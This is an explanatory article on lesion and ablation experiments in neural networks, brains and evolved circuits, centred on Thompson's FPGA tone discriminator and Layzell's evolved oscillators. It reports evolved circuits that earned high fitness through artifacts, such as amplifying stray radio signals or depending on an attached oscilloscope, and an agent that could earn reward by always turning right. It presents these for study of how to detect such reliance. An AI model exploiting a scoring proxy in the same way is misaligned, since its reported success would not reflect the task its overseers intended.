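# Lesion and ablation analysis of evolved and trained systems: finding what a solution relies on

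## What does removing a part of a system show?

A removal experiment removes part of a working system and measures how the system's performance changes. Researchers run such experiments on brains, electronic circuits and computer programs, mostly when they can see that a system succeeds but cannot tell from its construction how. Lesion studies in neurology go back to the early nineteenth century, when the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut parts out of animals' brains. *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* credits him as the first to show by experiment that different parts of the nervous system have different functions. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, where he used it to mean removing one component of a program and observing the change in performance.

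Newell had in mind programs that engineers had built piece by piece. Each component had a known purpose, and the open question was how much it contributed. Much of machine learning still uses the word "ablation" that way. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that ablation studies often justify a design choice after the fact, by showing that a new module brings a measurable gain, and teach little about the model's internal structure. Systems produced by evolutionary search or training are harder to analyze because nobody gave their parts a purpose.

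### How a score produces a solution

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, such as wiring diagrams for a circuit, short programs, or sets of connection strengths for a neural network. The algorithm runs every candidate on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. It discards most of the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and often splices together pieces of two parents. It then repeats the process with the new population, sometimes for thousands of generations. A change spreads if the candidates that carry it score well, but the algorithm doesn't record why they score well.

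Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network of this kind to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They used an algorithm called NEAT, which alters a network's units, its connections and the strength of each connection. The researchers fixed the inputs in advance at 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game (a single frame does not show which way a laser shot is travelling), allowed six actions, and set the odds of adding and deleting connections to favour small networks. Within those limits, the algorithm selected networks only by their game score. The winning network averaged 337 points, against 148 for a program that picks actions at random and 1,652 for a human player. Although its complete wiring diagram fits on one page, Fakhar and Hilgetag still needed a long series of lesions to find out which units and links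 the score depended on.

Reinforcement learning usually improves one solution gradually instead of breeding many. An agent, a program that receives observations and chooses actions, begins by acting more or less at random in a game, a simulation or a physical setting. From time to time it receives a reward, a number that measures success. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations and those that led to low reward become less likely. After millions of adjustments, the agent may perform very well. Its developers chose the reward, the observations, the size of the network and the learning rule, but they did not choose what each unit computes. The reward also does not distinguish between agents that earn the same amount for different reasons. If the exit of every training maze is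 on the right, an agent that looks for exits and an agent that always turns right will earn equal rewards.

### What an experimenter can remove

The most familiar target is an internal part, such as a neuron, connection, transistor or line of code. Removing one is called a lesion, though machine-learning researchers call it an ablation and people who study evolved programs often call it a knockout. In a neural network, researchers usually set the output of a neuron or a whole layer to zero while the network runs, and record the drop in accuracy. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes this as a common first step towards understanding a model, because it is simple.

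An experimenter can also remove an input without changing the system's internals, by covering a camera, blanking out a region of an image or deleting a word from a sentence. The experimenter can also change the surroundings, by taking an object out of the room, cooling the laboratory, swapping the power supply or moving the program to another machine. Surroundings need separate tests because a system can depend on something that nobody listed as an input. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit from the 1990s is a well-known example. Similarly, the temperature of a robot's processor may affect the robot's behaviour even if no sensor measures it.

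Whatever the target, the experimenter first measures the intact system over enough trials to learn how much its score varies by chance, then removes the target and measures again. The scores also need a sensible baseline. When Fakhar and Hilgetag replaced all 12 inputs of their network with noise, its average score fell from 337 to 175. Random play scores 148, so the network kept 27 of its 189-point advantage over random play, or one seventh. That describes how little it could do without seeing the game much better than a comparison with zero, by which it kept about half of its score. In a second control, they kept the inputs intact but shuffled the connection strengths, and the average dropped to 129. The score therefore depended both on seeing the game and on the particular strengths that the search had found.

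Fakhar and Hilgetag held the connection strengths fixed throughout their lesion experiments, so the network could not learn to compensate for the damage. By contrast, engineers who run an ablation study to justify a design commonly train a new model without the module, which tests whether some solution can do without it. To find out whether a finished system relies on a part, one has to remove the part from that system and let nothing else adapt.

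When an experimenter removes a part from software or electronics, the parts downstream usually still read some value where its signal used to arrive, so the experimenter has to supply a replacement value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common choices: zero, the signal's average over many inputs, the signal with random noise added, or the value that the same part produced on a different input. Clamping a part means leaving it in place but holding its output constant. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that using zero can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally, which would make a part look more important than it is. In large trained networks, the choice of replacement value can change the conclusion.

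### Necessity and sufficiency

Most removal experiments test whether a part is necessary, meaning that performance falls without it. To test whether a part is sufficient, the experimenter keeps it, removes everything else, and checks whether performance holds up.

Suppose a smoke alarm has two detectors wired to one siren, and either detector can set the siren off. The alarm fails without the siren, so the siren is necessary. It is not sufficient, because it stays silent if both detectors are missing. Removing either detector alone leaves the alarm working, so neither detector is necessary, but either one is sufficient together with the siren. Removing parts one at a time would therefore identify the siren as important and miss both detectors. For this reason, systems with interacting parts call for removing parts in combination.

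Before operating for epilepsy or a brain tumour, surgeons may stimulate a site on the cortex to disable it briefly. If the patient's speech falters, they try to spare that site. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* explains that sparing it does not guarantee that speech will survive, because the operation may remove other tissue that speech needs. To guarantee that, surgeons would need to identify and spare every site on which speech depends. Inferring the damaged site from a symptom fails for a similar reason. After the discovery that damage to Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe, impairs speech production, some researchers assumed that a patient with this impairment must have damage there. They were justified in inferring only that there was damage somewhere in the system that produces speech.

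### Reliance and legitimacy

A solution relies on a part, input or condition if its performance depends on it. A well-run removal experiment can establish this, but judging whether the solution *ought* to rely on that thing requires knowing what the task is for. Suppose a Space Invaders player relies on the aliens firing in a fixed rhythm that one version of the game happens to have. This is fine if the purpose is to score well on that version. If the score was supposed to measure the ability to dodge shots, the rhythm is an artifact, meaning a feature of the test that produces a good score without the ability. A mechanism is legitimate only if the purpose of the task allows it and it is still available wherever people mean to use the solution. A player that depended on the rhythm would fail the second condition if someone installed a version with irregular fire.

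Setting the judgement against the fact gives four possible results.

| | Performance falls after the removal | Performance survives the removal |
|---|---|---|
| **The thing should matter** | Expected: the solution uses what the task requires | **Sign of an artifact:** the solution succeeds without something essential |
| **The thing should not matter** | **Sign of an artifact:** the solution fails without something irrelevant | Expected: the solution ignores a distraction |

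*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recommends removing inputs both to find out which ones a model needs and to check that it doesn't use any it shouldn't. In one study it cites, researchers masked the foreground of each image, leaving only the background. If the classifier had still answered correctly, it would have belonged in the upper right cell of the table, because the foreground contained what it was supposed to classify.

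One of the two warning cells is more informative than the other. When a delivery robot gets lost after someone takes a poster off the corridor wall, the experimenter has found the artifact, or something close to it. When a program still answers questions about a passage correctly after the experimenter deletes the passage, reading the passage clearly does not explain the score. But the right answers could come from anything that remains, such as the wording of the questions, the order of the options, or answers memorised in training, and the experimenter has to remove more things to find the source. The two expected cells are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only the things that somebody thought of removing. A solution can pass every such test while relying on something nobody suspected.

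### Gregory's radio

The British psychologist Richard Gregory published the best-known warning about this kind of experiment in 1961. Removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but that does not mean the resistor's job was to suppress howls. The resistor may have set a voltage, and without that voltage an amplifier may feed its own output back into itself. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, Gregory called what remains after a removal "a modified total system", in which every remaining part works differently because its internal environment has changed. A lesion therefore shows what the remaining system does, but does not by itself show what the missing part did.

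Doubts like this are nearly as old as the method. Flourens's experiments tested Franz Joseph Gall's claim that separate mental faculties sit in separate regions of the brain, and *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts Gall's objections to them. Gall asked how anyone could remove one part of a brain without affecting its neighbours. He also objected that even after a clean removal, the loss of a function would not show that the missing part had been solely responsible for it. The first objection had force at the time, because Flourens lacked the instruments for precise lesions. He found no specific deficits from small lesions and then removed large structures. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* reports that these results led him to conclude that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the whole cerebrum. Precision is much less of a problem in software,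 where an experimenter can delete exactly one connection and then restore it. Gall's second objection applies to a neural network as much as to a brain.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with faulty video, and finds that the damage in all of them overlaps on the video card. The conclusion that the video card is necessary for a proper display is true, but it does not explain how a computer draws a picture. Brown takes the standard for an explanation from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio: an engineer who has traced the circuit can build another radio from the diagram, while a biologist who has removed one transistor from each of a hundred radios cannot. *Causal Abstraction* shows the same limit formally.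 It needs only three variables to represent an ablation study (the input, the output, and a two-position switch for the part under test), and none of them describes what the part computes.

Gregory's argument is a weaker objection when the question is what a system relies on. The howl does show that normal sound depends on the resistor, which is all the table above requires. But the argument still applies to the lower left cell, where a solution fails after losing something irrelevant, because the removal itself may have caused the failure. For example, a network might have an input that stayed close to 5 throughout training and carried no information about the task. The rest of the network has adjusted to that constant, so setting the input to 0 may make the score collapse, as though the network had been relying on a hidden cue. Holding the input at 5 instead would leave the score unchanged.

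## What did the dissection of Thompson's evolved circuit find?

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit that distinguishes between two tones. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he then disabled more and more of its components to find out which it needed. Of the 100 available, 32 were enough. A few of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the output got worse when he disabled them. In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell worked out how most of the circuit operates and why the unconnected components matter, but they did not identify the physical effect its timing depends on.

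### The task and the search

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. His chip had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of its four neighbours' signals and can also pass one neighbour's signal straight through to another. Thompson gave the search a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, fixed the positions of one input and one output, and held all the other cells constant. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specifies a complete circuit. No setting can damage this type of chip, so the search could try any string.

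The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between low and high, with a frequency of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by counting the ticks during each wave, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one wave at 1 kHz lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

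The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, gave one reading of the output for each burst. The computer then calculated the fitness:

*fitness* = ⅕ × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

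A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs between the two tones. A circuit that does the task perfectly scores about 2, and one that ignores its input scores about 0. The vertical bars make any difference positive, so either tone can produce the high output.

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, about 1/30,731 and 1/30,528, correct for a small bias in the integrator, which measured the circuit's output. When a circuit merely copied its input to its output, the integrator's readings for the two tones differed by about 0.7 percent. Without the correction, this difference gave such circuits a small score even though they did not distinguish the tones, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson also had to abandon an earlier scoring method based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. That method gave no credit for small improvements, and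 attempts using it failed.

For each new generation, the algorithm kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, favoring high scorers. It spliced two parents together with probability 0.7 and made an average of 2.7 random changes per string. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one was roughly copying its input. By generation 2,800 the output was right for both tones apart from rapid glitches on the 10 kHz tone, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson writes that some of the waveforms along the way would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". At one stage the output oscillated slightly, faster than the chip's logic can switch, at a voltage just below the normal high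 level. The manufacturer meant each cell to act as a logic gate, but a cell is physically a group of transistors that amplifies voltages, and the search had selected for any transistor behaviour that raised the score. Thompson therefore could not assume that a diagram of logic gates and wires would contain everything that mattered.

### Clamping the cells

He still began by tracing every path in the wiring along which a signal could reach the output, and he crossed out the cells and wires that were on none of them. He kept inputs that a cell's logical function ignores, because he did not know how the cells really behave in feedback loops. About half of the cells and wires remained. This step involved no experiment, and it would find all the relevant cells only if cells affect each other solely through their wires.

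Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it to 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness. If the fitness dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped. It then picked another cell and tested each new clamp with all the retained ones still in place.

This avoids the problem with the smoke alarm in the previous section, where removing either detector alone does no harm. A clamping search would disable one detector, and the alarm would still work. Disabling the other would then stop the alarm from working, so the search would end with the siren and one detector. These form a minimal sufficient set, meaning that they keep the behaviour when all other parts are removed, and that neither can be removed without losing it. Which detector remains depends on the order in which the search tries them. The same could be true of cells in Thompson's circuit,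 and 100 cells allow far too many combinations to try them all. He ran the search several times.

Clamping a cell fixed the output of the cell's own function but did not affect wires that passed through the cell on their way elsewhere, so a clamped cell could still carry other signals. Because the program chose between 0 and 1 at random, it could clamp a cell successfully at one value after failing at the other. If the circuit still works with a cell clamped at 1, this shows only that it doesn't need the cell's output to change, and it may still need the constant 1.

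In the top left corner of the array, clamping certain cells reduced fitness too little to detect above the measurement noise, so the program kept the clamps. Once it had clamped all of these cells, the circuit was noticeably worse. For example, if noise hides any loss below 1 percent, ten clamps that each reduce fitness by half a percent will all pass the test, but together they will make the circuit about 5 percent worse. A comparison with the intact circuit would reveal the total loss but not which clamps to undo. Thompson had already made the tests longer than those used during evolution, which reduces the noise but slows the search.

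Thompson finally settled these cases by hand. Guided by the results of the automatic runs, he applied a clamp and watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes, looking for occasional spikes. The boundary of the working circuit in that corner therefore depends partly on how long he watched and how small a fault he counted.

The remaining circuit had 32 cells, and holding the other 68 constant all at once had no visible effect. Thompson suggests that evolution may have favoured a small circuit. Evolutionary algorithms of this kind can favour solutions that most random changes don't harm, and a random change is less likely to hit a cell the circuit uses if it uses fewer of them.

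### Cells with no connection to the output

The grey cells in Thompson's diagram of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output, so he had crossed them out when he traced the wiring. But performance suffered when he clamped them, so they had to be influencing the other cells by some route other than the normal wires. Thompson thought the most likely explanation was a very local interaction with neighbouring components. He suggested that this might happen through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one component induces a signal in another nearby.

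Some grey cells mattered more than others. Clamping one in the top left corner caused stray pulses in the output or a short delay in its response to a change of tone. Clamping one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit. The output of that cell's function was not routed anywhere, but two wires that the circuit used passed through the cell.

The removal experiment showed that the circuit relied on the grey cells, which the wiring diagram had missed. An engineer who copied the circuit from the diagram would have left them out, and the copy would have worked badly. But the experiment did not show what the cells contributed. As Gregory warned with his example of the howling radio, a stray pulse after clamping a cell does not mean that the cell's job was to suppress stray pulses. To explain the effect, Thompson needed to know what the rest of the circuit was doing.

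### Looking for the timer

In 1997 Thompson still couldn't explain the circuit. "I don't have the faintest idea how it works," he told the journalist Clive Davidson (*Creatures from primordial silicon*, *New Scientist*, 1997). The analysis that he and Layzell published in 1999 had a practical purpose, which was to find out whether the circuit might suddenly behave differently after running normally for a long period. Even a simple circuit with feedback can do this, perhaps permanently, and the search had tested each circuit for only five seconds at a time.

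They listed several tactics for analysing the circuit because they did not expect its parts to have neatly separate functions, which nothing in the search had favoured. An analyst can change the temperature, supply voltage or input, replace parts of the circuit, and inject signals at internal points. Some parts may be simple enough for mathematical analysis even if the whole circuit is not. Simulating the circuit or rebuilding it from different components can show which properties of the original hardware it needs. Power consumption rises when internal voltages change, so measuring it reveals activity inside the chip, and a tuned radio receiver may pick up emissions from the same activity. The analyst can also examine an evolved circuit's ancestors, or compare it with slightly different circuits from the same population that work equally well.

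The researchers first assumed, for the sake of argument, that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, labelled A, B and C. All three contained loops, in which a gate's output returns to affect its own input. But many of the gates in A and B had an input that could override the others, as a single 0 forces the output of an AND gate to 0. Whenever the circuit's input was high, these gates broke every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts settled at fixed values, which they held until the input went low. Part C, which produced the output, was a loop that could hold its value indefinitely.

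Thompson and Layzell then tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. The 1 kHz wave is high for 500 microseconds at a time, and the 10 kHz wave for 50. After one short pulse the output went high, and it stayed high through further short pulses until a long one switched it back to low. The output changed only after a pulse ended, and it reached the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. The time between pulses made no difference, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after each pulse. So the circuit responds to the length of individual high pulses, although no test during evolution had required it to.

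This was hard to reconcile with the logic diagram. According to the diagram, parts A and B stop changing after the first 20 nanoseconds of a pulse that lasts at least 50,000 nanoseconds, and the output showed that part C was not changing either. Yet immediately after the pulse, the output depended on how long the pulse had been. An ordinary timer changes steadily while it runs, but the gates in this circuit seemed not to change for nearly the whole pulse.

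Thompson and Layzell checked the most obvious explanation, that something was still moving through the loops unnoticed, and found no sign of it. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Some of these connections disturbed the circuit or stopped it from working, but in every loop they could observe at least one signal while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and they saw no activity during the pulse. Finally, they used two cells on the chip to build a detector for signals that might be too brief for their instruments, and it detected nothing in any of the loops.

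Thompson and Layzell also tried to reproduce the circuit without the chip. A computer simulation confirmed that the gates would settle within a few tens of nanoseconds, but the simulated circuit never distinguished between the pulses, even when they varied the delays and the stray capacitances (unintended charge storage between neighbouring conductors). They then built the circuit from separate chips, copying the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version did not work either. Both attempts amount to large-scale removal experiments that keep the logical design but remove the particular piece of silicon. Either failure alone might be due to a poor copy, but together with the measurements on the chip itself, they are good evidence that the timing depends on some physical property that the logic diagram leaves out.

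### The first ancestor that could tell the tones apart

The computer had saved data throughout the evolutionary run, which made it possible to find the first circuit that responded to the frequency of its input. Its behaviour was much cruder than the final circuit's and easier to understand. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated for a long time at one of two frequencies, depending on the length of the pulse. The circuit's immediate predecessor also oscillated after a pulse, but always at the lower frequency.

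The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. Both circuits had the same loops, so signals circulating in those loops could hardly explain why only one circuit responded to pulse length. This was further evidence for a physical effect outside the logic.

Comparing a circuit with its parent has an advantage over damaging it, because both circuits are intact, they differ in only a handful of bits, and one has an ability that the other lacks. An early ancestor may also show a mechanism more clearly than its descendants do, because later generations refine the output until it reflects little except the demands of the task. The final circuit's steady output of 0 or 5 volts, for example, gives no hint of an oscillation. *Understanding Inherent Qualities of Evolved Circuits* (Layzell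 and Thompson, 2000) used evolutionary history for another purpose, to predict how well a circuit tolerates faults.

Thompson and Layzell used the ancestor as a guide and found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, the loops in part A start oscillating again in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C use this difference during roughly the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output high or low. The loop in part C then holds the output steady while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. The researchers could reproduce the role of B and C in simulation.

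This also explained the grey cells. Parts B and C give the right answer only if signals from part A reach them with the right delays, and every grey cell lies on or beside the path of those signals. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays in their simulation, the effects resembled those of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells evidently adjust the timing of signals that pass close by, which fits the minor faults that followed when Thompson clamped most of them. It remained open whether they do so through the power supply, electromagnetic coupling or some other way, and whether such a dependence should count as an artifact.

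Thompson and Layzell also could not explain how part A retains any trace of the pulse's length. They ruled out activity in the circuit, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 before it settles. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse and so changes the state from which part A starts, but they had not found this capacitance.

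Thompson and Layzell did not know how the timer works, but they still judged the circuit very unlikely to misbehave suddenly after a long period of normal operation. Every high stretch of the input returns the whole circuit to the same fixed logical state, which happens at least 1,000 times a second when either tone is playing. A fault that built up slowly over hours would have to survive all of those resets.

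### What popular accounts got wrong

Many retellings of the famous circuit's story exaggerate its oddity. Thompson's paper gives a total of 32 cells, including the five unconnected ones, as does Taubes's *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a *Discover* article based on a visit to Thompson's laboratory. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular retelling, gives the circuit 37 working cells, five of them unconnected. That number probably goes back to Davidson's article, which counts 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output. Damn Interesting also says that the chip could no longer discriminate between the tones if Thompson disabled any one of the five. Only one grey cell caused severe damage when Thompson disabled it, and two of the circuit's wires ran through that cell.

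This circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the laboratory had gone through during the evolutionary run, although Taubes writes that Thompson's circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees. In the middle of that range, the chip's case was at about 31 °C. At that temperature the output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, so both test tones were well clear of the region in between. Heat moved this region towards higher frequencies and cold moved it towards lower ones. Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Each time, the output for one of the tones flicked to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time.

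The circuit depended on the particular silicon it had evolved on, but less completely than is usually claimed. Thompson loaded the whole final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region did worse, and another member worked perfectly. He and Layzell reported that performance was degraded on a different chip of the same model, which is milder than the complete failure Taubes describes.

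Other evolved circuits have fared worse when moved to other chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three more chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. They had to use a modern chip because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's soon after his experiments, and for years no widely available replacement had public documentation of its settings. In 2022 *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported a new tone discriminator, evolved by repeating Thompson's experiment on current hardware. This shows that an evolutionary search can solve the task on a second type of chip. But the new circuit evolved separately on different silicon and may keep time in another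 way, so studying it would not necessarily reveal what part A of Thompson's circuit was using.

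## How were evolved circuits found to depend on their surroundings?

Paul Layzell, who helped to analyse Thompson's tone discriminator, also evolved circuits at the University of Sussex. Some of them worked only because of conditions that no circuit diagram would show, such as radio signals from nearby computers or the order in which a computer had set the switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes most of these cases. A clamping search like Thompson's could not have found these dependencies, because it tests only the cells of the circuit.

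### A board built for analysis

Measuring instruments cannot reach the inside of an FPGA, so Layzell built a board for testing evolved circuits. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes how a researcher plugs ordinary components such as transistors into the board, where about 1,500 electronic switches can join their pins in any combination. A computer can set all the switches in less than a millisecond. As in Thompson's experiment, a string of bits specifies a circuit and the algorithm tests it on real hardware, but on this board an analyst can also probe any wire or unplug a transistor by hand.

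The switches are harder to examine because they are semiconductor devices packed 128 to a chip, and an analyst can probe only their input and output connections. A closed switch behaves much like a small resistor, but it also has a little capacitance, which an evolved circuit might use. Layzell planned to check for this by setting up the same circuit through different switches and rebuilding it with plain resistors in their place.

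### Rewarding a circuit before it oscillates

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor that releases its charge through a resistor. Slow oscillators need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. He gave the search ten transistors and a target frequency of 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second.

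In preliminary runs he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation. This failed because a network of transistors oscillates only under precise electrical conditions, which random wiring almost never produces. He therefore decided to reward the amplitude of any output signal, even noise, to get the search started. The fitness function was:

*fitness* = *a* + *k* × (lowest *f* / highest *f*) × (25,000 − | 25,000 − *f* |)

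Here *a* is the output's average amplitude and *f* is its average frequency, over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly 25 kHz. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest is 1 when the frequency is steady and smaller when it varies. The constant *k* converts frequencies to voltages, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts, so the second term is at most 3.

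Layzell had guarded against two kinds of false success. A circuit whose frequency was 60 Hz or less scored only *a*, so it could not earn the second term by picking up hum from the 50 Hz British mains supply. He also used a separate device to convert the frequency to a voltage before the computer took its readings, because a fast signal sampled directly can look like a slow one, an error called aliasing. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports evolved circuits that met their target this way, through a harmonic, or whole-number multiple, of the intended frequency.

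Ten of the 20 runs produced a circuit that oscillated within 1 percent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first oscillators evolved entirely on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

### The radios

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

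The amplitude term made this possible. A circuit that amplifies stray noise scores higher than one with a flat output, so amplifiers could spread through the population long before any circuit oscillated. The frequency converter responded to any signal above 10 millivolts, from any source. Once an amplified radio signal passed that level, the circuit could also score on the second term if the signal was close to the target frequency. Most of a radio's score probably came from the second term, because 50 millivolts of amplitude adds only 0.05 if *a* is also in volts. The signal had to stay steady only for the 2 milliseconds that the 20 readings took, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. An observer could watch it on an oscilloscope for much longer.

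A radio receiver needs an aerial, and this one also needed an input that drew almost no current from the weak signal. The metal tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. They were connected to an open switch, which normally counts as no connection on a circuit diagram but has an impedance (resistance to a changing current) of at least 100 million ohms.

Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also raised their output voltage when someone brought a hand close to the board. The voltage stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed. Bird and Layzell took this as confirmation of the very high input impedance, since an ordinary input would drain away such a small influence.

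The hand test is good evidence that these circuits could pick up weak electrical signals from the room, but it does not show that the PCs produced the signal that earned the high scores. Bird and Layzell do not report switching off the PCs or shielding the board to see whether the signal disappeared. Their explanation fits the unstable output and the high impedance, but it is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), for example, describes a single circuit that "cheated" by passing a computer's hum straight through to the oscilloscope.

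### The oscilloscope that completed a circuit

Layzell had found a clearer case in an earlier experiment. He had evolved a NOT gate, which outputs a high voltage when its input is low and vice versa. The search could use two transistors, and after 2,500 generations it produced a gate whose output looked nearly perfect on the oscilloscope. But the circuit had no connection to the board's 0-volt line, and without one it should not have worked.

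The oscilloscope attached to the gate's output provided the path. Its input let a tiny current through to 0 volts, as a 10-million-ohm resistor would. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

Removing or exchanging the listed components did not reveal that the gate relied on the oscilloscope. Unplugging one of the two transistors had no apparent effect on the score when Layzell tried it, and replacing the whole transistor board with others made almost no difference. Watching the gate on an oscilloscope could not reveal the problem either, because the oscilloscope supplied the missing connection. The clue was a gap in the wiring diagram that something else had to be filling. A later NOT gate, evolved with ten transistors, did not need the oscilloscope, so the dependence was specific to the earlier solution.

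Unplugging an oscilloscope removes a resistance, the capacitance of the cable, and a length of wire that might act as an aerial, so the failure alone does not show which of these mattered. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit worked in a computer simulation in which a resistance represented the oscilloscope. This is much stronger evidence than the unplugging because it restores only one of the oscilloscope's properties, and the circuit evidently needed no others. The result also addresses Gregory's worry that a removal may cause a failure by disturbing what remains.

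The simulation used mathematical models of the transistors. Connecting a 10-million-ohm resistor to the actual board in place of the oscilloscope would have tested the explanation on the real transistors.

### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again when the computer reloaded them onto the board, whether the iron was on or off, so they did not need the iron or any interference it might have put into the power supply.

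Disconnecting the iron stopped the circuit, apparently by sending a tiny disturbance through the supply voltage despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. The circuit did not rely on the iron itself. An experimenter can mistake the effect of removing an object for reliance on that object in any system whose present behaviour depends on its recent past. To check, the experimenter can restart the system with the object already gone. If the system works, only the act of removal did the harm.

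The circuit also depended on the order in which the computer set its switches. When the computer reloaded the circuit in a different order, it failed to oscillate, even though every switch ended up in the same position. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge, which only the original sequence left behind. This would also explain the effect of the soldering iron. If the circuit could either oscillate or stay silent with the same wiring, the original sequence would start it oscillating and a small disturbance could silence it.

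But they did not identify the charge, and changing the order in which the switches are set alters many voltages along the way. To test the suggestion, an experimenter could set the switches in an order that fails, then put a charge on one wire at a time. If one of these charges started the oscillation, that would show what the original sequence had supplied.

### Exchanging identical parts

Bird and Layzell also replaced the transistors in the oscillators with others of the same type. The frequency changed by as much as 30 percent, which could shift a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz.

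Transistors of the same type can differ considerably. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common model whose current gain (how strongly it amplifies) is typically 350 but can be anywhere from 200 to 800. An engineer can build an amplifier from one particular BC109 and two resistors, but it would fail with a different BC109. Practical designs use about four times as many components besides the transistor, so that the amplifier works with any transistor whose gain is above some minimum. Layzell's search tested the oscillators with only one set of transistors, so a design scored no higher if it would also work with another set.

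The exchange shows that the frequency depends on some property that varies between individual transistors, but not which property. Thompson had found that an oscillator evolved in simulation combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slow one. Probing one of Bird and Layzell's typical oscillators ruled out this mechanism. They then simulated the evolved circuits, including all the stray capacitance they expected the real ones to have, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

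Like the simulation of Thompson's circuit, the simulations of the NOT gate and the oscillators removed everything their programmers did not model. The simulated NOT gate worked, so its short list of parts, including the resistance of the oscilloscope, was sufficient. The simulated oscillators failed, which is harder to interpret because the simulations may have been poor copies. Bird and Layzell thought that the switches almost certainly played an important role, but they could not measure the circuitry inside them.

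### Looking for conditions that nobody listed

Layzell made these discoveries by watching an output that looked wrong, noticing a gap in a diagram, and seeing a circuit stop when something else in the laboratory changed. Testing a list of components one by one would never have led an analyst to the PCs across the room. Jason Lohn, who led research on evolved hardware at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that researchers sometimes powered a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and that many of the most promising circuits stopped working when the wire was fixed. The circuits had evolved with the fault, so the repair removed something they relied on.

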